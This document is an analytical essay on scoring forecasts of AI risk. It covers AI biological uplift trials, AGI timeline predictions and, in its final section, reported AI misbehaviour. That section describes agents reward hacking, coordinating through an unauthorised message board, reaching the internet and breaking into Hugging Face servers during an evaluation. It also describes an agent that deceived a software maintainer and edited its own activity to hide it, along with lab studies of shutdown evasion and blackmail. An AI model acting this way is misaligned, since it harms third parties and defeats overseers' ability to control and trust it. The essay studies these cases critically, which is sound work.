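The participants mostly used models that are now more than a year old, and the models caused some of their failures. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), written for RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, reviews the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. It examines one step that required no manual skill, choosing the right materials and method for a task.

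In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had passed this step and only 12 of them finished the task, which made poor manual skill look like the problem. But many of the 56 had requested several materials, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination that could have worked, so the success rate in the manual part may have been as high as 41 percent (12 out of 29) rather than 21 percent.

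Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and were worse at handling badly written questions. If this is right, part of the apparent failure at the third link happened at the second, in a step that better models can fix. Manual skill still matters, because 17 of the 29 people who had made workable choices failed anyway. SecureBio also has an interest in the result. Two of the people behind the 2023 MIT paper were affiliated with SecureBio, and a finding that AI is more dangerous than the trial suggested supports what they had said.

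The models have changed in other ways. *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026) describes GPT-Rosalind, a model for research in biology and drug discovery that OpenAI introduced in April 2026. People have also had another year of practice with AI. In the 2025 trial, 40 percent of the participants with access to AI never uploaded a picture of their work to the model.

None of this shows that a repeat would succeed. After seeing the first result, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected only 7 percent of people with AI to finish a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. Their earlier forecasts were too high, so they may have overcorrected. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, so Amodei's time frame ended without a proper test. The METR post suggests running such trials about twice a year. The first trial cost $1.9 million,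 and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

### Attempts, and the effect of safeguards

Some evidence on the fourth link appeared in September 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described how the company had disrupted malicious uses of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reported that five cases could have supported the development of biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that make dangerous viruses more dangerous. Scientists also run such experiments to prepare for epidemics.

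Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic was more cautious, writing that the cases were not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude" and that it is hard to tell what such users intend. A coder should follow Anthropic's reading, because people asked AI for worrying help but nobody has shown that any of them was preparing an attack. Researchers linked to governments also don't fit Amodei's warning very well, because he was worried about people who previously lacked the expertise.

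The absence of attacks is even harder to interpret. Suppose a warner thought there was a 20 percent chance of an AI-assisted attack by July 2026 if companies did nothing, and a sceptic thought there was no chance. If the companies had done nothing, three years without an attack would lower a listener's trust in the warner from 50 to 44 percent. If they had introduced safeguards that stopped nine attacks in ten, the warner's estimate would have been 2 percent, and the same three years would lower the listener's trust only to 49.5 percent.

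This is the usual problem of prevented harm, and safeguards must not be used to excuse every warning that fails. People can check how well safeguards work, and the evidence is mixed. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 percent of participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Kaelber (2026) notes in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that the five users Anthropic caught had hidden which countries they were in. Safeguards on Claude also do nothing about models that anyone can download and alter, which Amodei had warned about in 2023. If those models become good enough to meet his description and there are still no attacks, companies' safeguards will explain much less of their absence.

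OpenAI has said that it would be unacceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how much protection is enough. This policy is sensible, but it means that the companies best placed to prove the warning right are working to prevent the attacks that would do so. The laboratory trials, run with the filters off, are therefore better evidence for a scorer than any number of years without an attack.

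### The sceptics and the experts

Sceptics think the last three links are much harder than the first two. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina points out that AI helps people acquire knowledge faster, but somebody still has to grow and handle dangerous organisms. She expects that to remain true for the foreseeable future. Biology also imposes trade-offs, since a virus that kills its hosts quickly has less chance to spread. She does not dismiss the danger, and lists as an open question how much of the barrier is knowledge rather than skill.

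Some biologists go further and dismiss the threat, according to Kaelber, who researches AI-assisted bioengineering and how viruses jump between species. He names Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, AI experts with experience in designing viruses, and thinks they encourage complacency. Kaelber himself thinks AI already lets moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in dangerous ways, but that it cannot design a virus from scratch or get anyone past the controls on the supplies they would need.

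People who take the warnings seriously reply that beginners were never the main danger. Someone with a biology degree has less left to learn, recognizes bad advice and asks better questions. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts' accuracy improved more than three times as much as students'. In 2026, Anthropic reported a significant difference in its system card, or safety document, for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning tasks with AI and 0.37 without, although none of the plans was fully workable. Kaelber describes a similar change in specialized design tools. About one in a thousand computer-designed proteins worked as intended in 2022, and about half did by 2025, so a small team can now attempt what once took a large one. No public laboratory trial seems to have compared experts with and without AI.

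I would accept this reply only from people who made the point before the 2025 trial. Sandbrink did so in 2023 by treating design tools as a separate danger, and OpenAI did so in June 2025 by mentioning "highly skilled actors" alongside beginners. If someone warned only about beginners and switched to experts after the null result, the later warning is a new one and needs its own entry and date.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

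The newest warnings are mostly as vague as those of 2023. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) reports that a Google DeepMind researcher said the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". No outcome could refute this statement, because it is only about what is possible. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, wants layers of defense in place before the capability to make AI-enabled weapons is undeniable, which is a precautionary call with no date.

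A survey of more than 100 national security experts, described by Bettelheim and Owens, comes closer to a forecast. Seventy percent said that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will do so within two to three years. The three-year deadline is September 2029. But the 70 percent figure combines experts who think AI already increases the risk with those who expect it to later, and scorers need a definition of "meaningfully" before they can score the claim. A reasonable definition would be that AI at least doubles the success rate in a laboratory trial, if the scorers adopt it now.

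### One warning, five scores

Amodei's testimony gets a different entry depending on which link the coder treats as the warning.

| Link | Evidence | State |
|---|---|---|
| Models know the biology | o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions | Partly confirmed |
| Beginners do better on paper | 4.16 times as accurate with AI | Partly confirmed |
| Beginners do better in the laboratory | 5.2% against 6.6% in mid-2025; no comparable trial since | Failed, if the 2025 trial decides it |
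| Somebody attempts an attack | Five worrying cases, intent unclear | Open, with no deadline |
| Mass harm follows | None known | Open; possibly prevented, if the coder applies the 2026 deadline |

The third link is the closest to his words, because he spoke of widening the range of people with the "technical capability" for an attack. Nobody had shown by July 2026 that AI could give beginners this capability, so he should lose some credit, but less than for a plain false alarm, because the only large test came a year before his deadline and could have missed a moderate effect. He also gets some credit for the second link, where the modest results of 2024 had grown into a large advantage by the end of his three years.

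## Scoring short timelines to artificial general intelligence

Amodei's biological warning has reached its deadline, but most forecasts that AGI is near point to 2027 or later. Anyone scoring these forecasts now has to look at how much time has passed without AGI arriving and whether the developments the forecasters expected along the way have happened.

### The technology and the harm

A forecast that AGI will arrive soon is a warning only if it includes a claim that AGI could be dangerous. Two people can both expect AGI in 2028 even if one thinks it will be safe and the other thinks it will kill everyone. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, but it took its description of such systems from an essay by Amodei about the good they might do.

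The coder should therefore enter the timeline and the risk from AGI as separate forecasts. Suppose a source gives AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2030, and a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Together these imply a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If AGI doesn't arrive by 2030, the first forecast loses credit and the second isn't scored. If AGI does arrive by then and no catastrophe follows, the first gains credit and the second loses a little.

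Evaluators already assess progress toward automating research separately from catastrophic risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July 2026 models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating research, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

### What quiet years are worth

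A forecaster who gives AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within four years, at a constant rate, gives it about a 16 percent chance each year. The probability of two years without AGI is 0.84 × 0.84, or 0.71. For a sceptic who gives AGI a 2 percent chance each year, that probability is 0.96. The likelihood ratio is 0.71/0.96, or 0.74, so a listener who gave the two views even odds should lower her confidence in the short timeline from 50 to 42 percent. After four years without AGI, it should be 35 percent. This is called a survival update, after the statistics of how long patients live or machines last.

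Most people with short timelines expect progress to speed up, so assuming a constant rate is unfair to them. If they gave AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving in the first two years and a 40 percent chance in the next two, two years without AGI would lower the listener's confidence in them only to 48 percent. After four years it would be 35 percent, the same as under the constant rate, but most of the drop would come in the last two years.

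The constant rate also explains why some forecasters' dates keep moving back. If two years pass without AGI, a forecaster who assumes this rate still gives it a 50 percent chance of arriving within the next four years, so her date moves back two years although her opinion hasn't changed. Her forecasts are consistent, but a listener should still trust the view less each time the date moves back.

### Scoring a probability

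Ryan Greenblatt tried to make Anthropic's forecast testable in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025. He assumed that the company meant a probability of about 50 percent, and put his own at 6 percent. He proposed that the forecast would clearly have failed if, by July 2027, AI was obviously unable to automate AI research, most remote scientific work or most remote office jobs.

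The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If powerful AI does not arrive by July 2027, Anthropic scores 0.25 and Greenblatt 0.004. If it does, Anthropic still scores 0.25 and Greenblatt scores 0.88. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and scores nearer zero are better. Greenblatt scores −0.06 if powerful AI does not arrive by the deadline and −2.81 if it does, while Anthropic scores −0.69 either way. Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters get the best average score by stating what they believe. Someone who believes the probability is 30 percent can expect a Brier score of 0.21 if she says so and 0.25 if she says 10 percent.

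A median date is the date by which a forecaster gives the event a 50 percent chance. It can't be scored alone because a 50 percent forecast gets 0.25 whatever happens, as in Anthropic's scores. We also can't tell from a median of 2028 whether the forecaster would be surprised to see no AGI by 2035. For that we need her probabilities for several dates.

### Milestones tell us more than waiting

Some milestones distinguish forecasts of fast AI progress from forecasts of slow progress much better than uneventful years do. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, in which AI agents attempt freelance projects that people had been paid to do. The best agent's work was at least as good as a professional's on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its new Claude Fable 5.2 model.

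Suppose the chance of a score above 40 percent by the end of 2026 had been 40 percent under the fast view and 5 percent under the slow view. With these invented figures, this result would raise a listener's confidence in the fast view from 50 to 89 percent. Two quiet years would then lower it only to 85 percent.

Forecasters have to record their milestones in advance. Greenblatt worked backwards from powerful AI arriving in March 2027 to the milestones that should come before it. In that scenario, AI would make Anthropic's research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost three times as fast by June and five times as fast by September, and would take over research engineering altogether by December.

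Estimates of how much AI speeds up coding vary by source. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as fast, which would put the company ahead of Greenblatt's schedule. But *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August by the *AI 2027* forecasters, gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate as only two times, even though he expects AGI sooner than most people do. It also cites a METR study that found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The staff's figure is probably too high. No company has announced the full automation that Greenblatt's schedule puts in December.

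Amodei had himself set an earlier milestone, predicting that AI would write 90 percent of code by some time between June and September 2025. Greenblatt thinks this did not come true in time, but also that it was a poor test. Anthropic's employees said that Claude sped them up by only 20 to 40 percent when it was probably already writing most of the code they kept.

### Kokotajlo's 2021 story

In August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story of what he thought would happen. He graded it himself in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives some of the dates he got wrong.

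| Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| AI training costs above $100 million, with revenue to match, in 2023 | Both happened in 2023 | None |
| US restricts chip exports to China in mid-2024 | Late 2022 | More than a year too late |
| AI beats people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 | Late 2022 | About three years too late |
| AI agents that browse the web and work for long periods in 2025 | They appeared in 2025 | None |
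| Chip shortage eases in 2024 | It got worse, and new factories ran late | Wrong direction |
| Hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users in 2026 | Billions, by Kokotajlo's estimate | Too low |
| Mass AI propaganda, and separate internets for rival political groups, by 2026 | Some propaganda, but no such split | Mostly wrong |

This is an impressive record for forecasts made up to five years ahead. His errors went in both directions, so he wasn't just predicting that everything would happen fast. He was right about what agents would be able to do but wrong about how they would be trained. He expected companies to use games like Diplomacy, but companies used mathematics, coding and web research problems.

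Kokotajlo predicted the technology much more accurately than the harm. The main social harm in his story was propaganda. He now says he was probably wrong about it, although he thinks its effects could be larger than anyone outside the platforms can see. Jack Clark drew a similar lesson from GPT-2.

The record makes Kokotajlo look somewhat better than it should, since people still discuss this essay partly because it did well. To estimate how good such forecasts usually are, one would need to include the other detailed stories written in 2021, even the forgotten ones. The boldest part is also still unresolved. Kokotajlo later wrote that he had imagined the story continuing with an AI takeover in 2027, but he never finished that chapter.

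### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, forecast AGI by 2027 in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of his main predictions. Three were on track, two were still open, two were too early to grade and one was clearly wrong. Aschenbrenner had expected open models, which anyone can download and run, to fade, but the best Chinese open models are only some months behind the leading models.

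A scorer using the coding sheet would be harsher. Its five states do not include "on track", because a prediction whose date lies ahead is still open, however well things are going. Aschenbrenner therefore has one failure and no hits among the eight predictions, which is too little for any verdict. The scorer also has to decide whether "by 2027" means before the year starts or before it ends. It usually means before the year ends, which gives him until December 31, 2027.

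### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027, and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Lifland, a co-author, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors wanted the most plausible story they could write at that level of detail, knowing that vaguer claims are more likely to be true. The detail makes the scenario unusually easy to grade, and they graded it in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and again in their August update.

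| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company earns $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | 0 to 2 months |
| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it |
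| Chinese models about six months behind in mid-2026 | About four months |

The forecast for the coding score was far too high. The best score when the forecast was made was 72 percent, so AI made less than a fifth of the predicted gain.

The authors combine such results by dividing actual progress by predicted progress. In February 2026 they estimated that progress was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75 percent, but they rejected that figure because almost half of the predictions were about computing power. This was honest, since the higher figure would have made their forecast look more accurate. By August they had raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. Part of the rise may come from dropping the older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmarks on which they had done so badly. They called public interest in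 AI their biggest error, but also wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey to measure it, which outside graders would be better placed to judge.

They calculated that coding would be fully automated in mid-2027 at 75 percent of the scenario's pace. Two later results suggest the pace has picked up. The August update put the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, at 161 and rising by 15 points a year. In November the research group Epoch AI reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. At the August rate, that 13-point gain should have taken about ten months.

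The other result comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. When they included models from all developers, their estimate fell to 1.4.

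In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up progress in AI software by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. If 80 percent of Anthropic's speed-up comes from AI, AI has sped up the company's progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is close to the scenario. The same calculation for all developers gives about 1.3, which is a clear miss. The comparison is rough because METR measured benchmark scores and its earlier period already included some help from AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes that reality is several months ahead of the scenario, which is too confident when the estimates range from 1.3 to 1.7. Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

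The scenario's other forecasts for 2026 are that a leading company will have $55 billion in annual revenue and be worth $2.5 trillion. The deadline for both is the end of December.

### Revised dates

Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year, or mode, for AGI to arrive, though many readers thought he and his colleagues were sure of that date. His median was already 2028, because a long tail of later dates pulled it past the mode. Scott Alexander, another co-author, described the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast one, meaning that things had about a 20 percent chance of going at least that quickly.

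The difference matters a great deal for credibility. A listener might start with 50 percent trust in these forecasters, as against a sceptic who gives AGI a 2 percent chance a year. If the forecasters gave AGI a 20 percent chance by the end of 2027 and it doesn't arrive, her trust should fall to 46 percent. If she thinks they gave it 90 percent, her trust will fall to about 10 percent. The "2027" in the title makes this misreading easy.

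According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), several newspapers in early 2026 compared the old mode with the new median, which made the delay look larger than it was. The forecasts did move later, though. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was around 2070 in 2018 and had moved to 2027 by the end of 2022. It stayed there until early 2025, then moved to December 2030 by January 2026. Eli Lifland's median went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then back to 2035.

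The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, then reversed direction and moved both men's medians for AGI about a year and a half earlier. One reason was that Kokotajlo revised his estimate of how often the length of coding task AI can complete doubles, from every five and a half months to about every four. Another was that, impressed by a new Claude model, he lowered his requirement for full coding automation from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one. The doubling time is a measurement that others can check, but the requirement for full automation is a judgment.

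A forecaster's old date has to stay on record after a revision. Otherwise, forecasters could erase a failure by changing their minds the week before the date arrived. Revising in both directions is a fairly good sign, because a forecaster who always revises in the same direction should have anticipated the next revision. But forecasters' revisions weren't very independent of one another. Wiblin (2026) describes the whole field shifting towards short timelines in early 2025 and away from them later that year.

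The August update will be harder to score because it now forecasts what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Anthropic has already delayed a training run, so the forecasters could argue that this condition has failed. A scorer should ask them now how long a delay would have to be to void the forecast.

### Forecasts of slow progress

People who expect slow progress should face the same tests. Greenblatt's near-term forecast has done well so far. He expected that by early 2027 AI would more often than not complete engineering tasks that take a skilled person a full day, and the best models now often do. He was less accurate about later progress. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30. If AI research is fully automated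 by then, his first forecast will get a poor Brier score of 0.72 and his second about 0.5. If not, they will get 0.02 and 0.09.

Other cautious forecasters missed in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey in which people predicted a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81 percent. They also underestimated AI companies' revenues by about half. FutureSearch (2026), whose forecasters had predicted a slower path than *AI 2027* did, admits that the scenario felt far-fetched at the time and that many of its details now look "scarily close" to reality.

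Marcus's forecast is harder to score. In the summer of 2025 he listed weaknesses of language models, including invented facts, bad planning and failure in unfamiliar situations, and wrote that it "beggars belief" that all of them would be solved in 24 to 36 months, which puts the deadline between mid-2027 and mid-2028. This is a very safe forecast because it is wrong only if every weakness is solved. If there were six independent problems, each with an 80 percent chance of being solved, the chance of solving all six would be only 26 percent. Marcus could be right even if AI had transformed most office work.

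Marcus also wrote that he saw no evidence that AI could outcompete human scientists except at menial work. This described 2025, so later events can't make it a false forecast, but it was out of date within about a year. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. "Quantifying the mathocalypse", a December analysis on the forum LessWrong, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Anyone who used Marcus's view to predict slow progress in science should lose credit.

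### What counts as AGI

Enthusiasts and sceptics disagree on what AGI is, so they can look at these results and say either that it arrived on time in 2026 or that it is nowhere near, without getting a fact wrong. Amodei's description of powerful AI includes proving unsolved theorems, which AI has done. It also includes doing any remote work better than the most capable people, but on the Remote Labor Index the best model still falls short of an ordinary professional on more than half of the projects.

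Even one person's forecasts can use different definitions. Kokotajlo's 2020 entry is for the "point of no return", his 2023 entry is for AI that could automate 99 percent of fully remote jobs, and his current ones are for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His dates may therefore have changed partly because the definitions did.

The AI Futures Project now also forecasts an "automated coder", AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. This is more precise but hard to observe, because no company has to make that choice and only insiders could say what it would do. Greenblatt's three kinds of automation are better, although he expects arguments about all but the first. A scorer who must choose one test could use a fixed set of remote jobs, with outside judges and a pass mark announced in advance.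 She should apply the same test to both Marcus and Amodei.

### Entries that are still open

Hinton's predicted range for the arrival of AI smarter than people starts in 2028, so the fact that it hasn't arrived yet doesn't count against him. If it arrived in 2027, he would be wrong because his range started too late.

In 2023 a writer on a forum about reducing global risks worried that, if timelines turned out to be longer than ten years, the alarm of 2023 would look "a bit silly" by 2028. Leaders who had staked their reputations on it would then be hard to persuade again just as the danger became real. Someone replied that AI would be doing such impressive things by 2033 that few people would think its critics had cried wolf. Another reader doubted this, expecting the public to enjoy the benefits and conclude that AI was harmless. In late 2026 the reply looks strong, at least about the technology,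 since the freelance and mathematics results came years before 2033. The other reader's doubt still stands, because impressive technology does not show that the warnings of harm were right.

The most recent entry, and one of the starkest, comes from Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He forecast harm by a clear deadline, November 2029, but gave no probability. If no takeover happens by then, a listener comparing him with a sceptic who gives a takeover a 1 percent chance would lower their trust in him from 50 to 45 percent if "high" means 20 percent, and to 34 percent if it means 50 percent. The coder should ask Christiano now which probability he meant, and whether a takeover that people reversed within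 a week would count.

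## Counting observed AI misbehavior as partial confirmation

Nothing like the takeover Christiano fears has happened. But in 2026 AI agents broke into outside companies' computers and disabled their own monitoring, and one gave a programmer a false account of what it had done. Theorists had described such behavior as early as 2007, so their warnings are marked as partly confirmed on the coding sheet. How much credit the theorists deserve depends on how likely the same behavior would have been if they were wrong.

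### The early claims

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In a March 2008 lecture, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot. Unless designed very carefully, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines, copy itself and try to steal resources. It would do this without malice, because being switched off would stop it from playing chess and extra computing power would help it play better. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom later called instrumental convergence.

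Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* checked the reasoning with decision theory and found that even an agent with randomly chosen desires has some bias towards preserving those desires and towards choices that leave less to chance. But the analysis supported only some of the tendencies Bostrom had listed, so a scorer shouldn't assume the theory made all of them nearly certain.

Omohundro also described a chess robot whose goal is to raise its internal count of victories. It could increase the count without playing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) calls this problem "reward hacking" and gives the example of an agent that finds and exploits a bug in its scoring function. Around the same time, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course.

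*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from a 2014 book, describes the best-known claim about deceiving overseers, the "treacherous turn". A weak AI behaves well and passes its tests in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer system. Once it is strong enough, it turns on people without warning. In Bostrom's story, anyone still worried by then struggles to be heard, partly because earlier alarmists have so often been wrong.

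Omohundro and Bostrom gave no dates and wrote about "sufficiently" powerful or strong systems, so for years no well-behaved AI could count against their claims. Because misbehaving AI can still count in their favor, it is important not to give them too much credit when it occurs.

### How much a match is worth

The likelihood ratio measures the credit here too, this time by comparing the theory with rival explanations of the behavior. Suppose an AI agent disables a monitor, and the theory had given this a probability of 0.9. A listener who doubts the theory might divide her belief among four rivals, with these invented figures:

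| Rival explanation | Share of her belief | Probability of the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Over-eager task completion: the agent pushes past limits to finish a job | 40% | 0.9 |
| Leading prompts: people's instructions invited the behavior | 20% | 0.6 |
| Imitation of fiction: the agent copies stories about rogue AI | 20% | 0.5 |
| An ordinary software fault | 20% | 0.1 |

The weighted average of the last column is 0.6. Dividing 0.9 by 0.6 gives 1.5, which raises the listener's trust in the theory from 50 to 60 percent. If she had considered only the software fault, she would have divided 0.9 by 0.1 to get 9, and her trust would have risen to 90 percent. Comparing the theory only with its weakest rival therefore inflates the theorists' credit.

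Over-eagerness is the rival explanation that is hardest to separate from the theory, because Omohundro's robot is itself over-eager about chess. The two explanations differ most in what they predict once an agent has finished its task or been told to stop. A merely over-eager agent has no particular reason to keep gathering resources or to protect itself from being switched off.

Ten reports of one behavior in one laboratory show how common the behavior is there, but as evidence for a theory about AI in general they are worth little more than one report. They usually involve similar models and the same training methods, and if those methods produced the behavior once, they are likely to produce it again. By contrast, ten independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would multiply the odds by 58 and raise the listener's trust from 50 to 98 percent.

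### The laboratory studies and the talking apes

In 2024 and 2025 researchers reported AI models that blackmailed a fictional employee, cheated at chess by rewriting the board, and overwrote a command to shut down. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and people took it as evidence of real language. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realizing it.

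Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute saw the same weaknesses in studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend. A researcher helped GPT-4 in the famous story in which it hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that he would solve a test designed to keep out bots. The researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf. In other studies, researchers told the model to achieve its goal at all costs, then gave it a way to do this that most people would consider wrong.

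Instructions like these make the behavior more likely under the rival explanations. If a merely obedient model would disable its oversight 85 percent of the time when told that only its goal matters, the ratio is 0.9/0.85, and the listener's trust rises only from 50 to 51 percent. The shutdown study has a similar problem, because the models were asked both to finish a set of math problems and to shut down partway through. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model could waver in the same way between two desserts if told to recommend one and also told that the other was better, and nobody would consider that a threat to humanity.

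Researchers who ran some of these studies accept much of the criticism, especially the need for comparison groups. They reply that one example is enough to prove that a behavior is possible and to refute any claim that a model never does it. They also defend words like "deceive", arguing that even if a model is only playing a character, its users still have to deal with that character. These are good replies, but they support a weaker claim than the theorists made, because they don't show how often an AI would behave this way in situations not designed to produce the behavior.

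### Hugging Face

The incidents of 2026 avoid some of this criticism because they involved real computers and real people. In the largest, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to May 12, when an agent that was supposed to be working alone left a note on a shared software server asking other agents for a missing file. The server became a message board where agents exchanged ways of reaching the internet. OpenAI unintentionally erased the board when it rebuilt the server in early July, but by July 8 agents had found another way to post. They then got into dozens of Hugging Face's servers. METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior independently and published their own report on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's.

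The agents were mostly trying to do well on the evaluation. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board during the attack. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but their reasoning shows that they expected the grading program to check their method too. It didn't, so the extra hacking didn't help them.

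Chasing a score is called reward hacking, and OpenAI found its likely source. During one training run that contributed to the main model, attempts to find hidden files and probe the system became more common, and training then reinforced them. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave a similar explanation in a September essay. He wrote that when a scoring program fails to detect cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely next time.

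Instrumental convergence also has some support. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and login details that might be useful to the whole group. Over-eagerness explains this less well, since an agent trying only to finish its own task would have had no reason to do it. But OpenAI thinks the habit of communicating spread from training in which agents were meant to work together, which would explain part of the teamwork without any drive for resources.

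Other predicted elements were missing. The agents used unauthorized channels, but they wrote out their plans in reasoning that OpenAI could read. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It describes no agent that resisted when staff stopped the evaluation or that copied itself to another machine. Several agents refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. The intruders obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, a real harm but tiny compared with what the theorists feared.

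Omohundro qualified his prediction with "unless explicitly counteracted." In a later test, OpenAI's models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT. This result is consistent with his qualified prediction, but also with nearly every rival explanation, because good instructions would also restrain an agent that was merely over-eager.

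How much the whole episode counts in the theorists' favor therefore depends on who they are compared with. A ratio of 9 seems reasonable if the comparison is with someone who thought language models were just elaborate autocomplete, but 1.5 is closer, and may be too high, if it is with an engineer who expected agents to cheat whenever a flawed scoring program rewarded it.

### Tests that reached the real internet

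According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, tests by Anthropic and Meta also reached the internet, both by accident. One of Meta's models then exploited a vulnerability at another company.

A leading prompt could explain much of what happens in accidents of this kind. Suppose testers tell a model that its targets are simulated when they are real. A model that believed this would attack the same systems whether or not it had the drives the theorists describe. Only what it did after seeing signs that the targets were real could support the theorists, and an over-eager model without those drives would be about as likely to do the same. Such a case should hardly change a listener's trust in the theorists.

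The UK AI Security Institute, where the ape comparison came from, produced stronger evidence of deception in the summer of 2026. According to Scientific American, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of a real software project, invented online identities and pressed one maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

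For this incident, we have the kind of count that Summerfield and colleagues had asked for. The institute found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, while the other five models tested took none. That fits poorly with a drive that should appear in advanced AI of any design, though those five may not have been advanced enough. The agent also deceived the target of its attack, whereas Bostrom warned about an AI that deceives the people supervising it.

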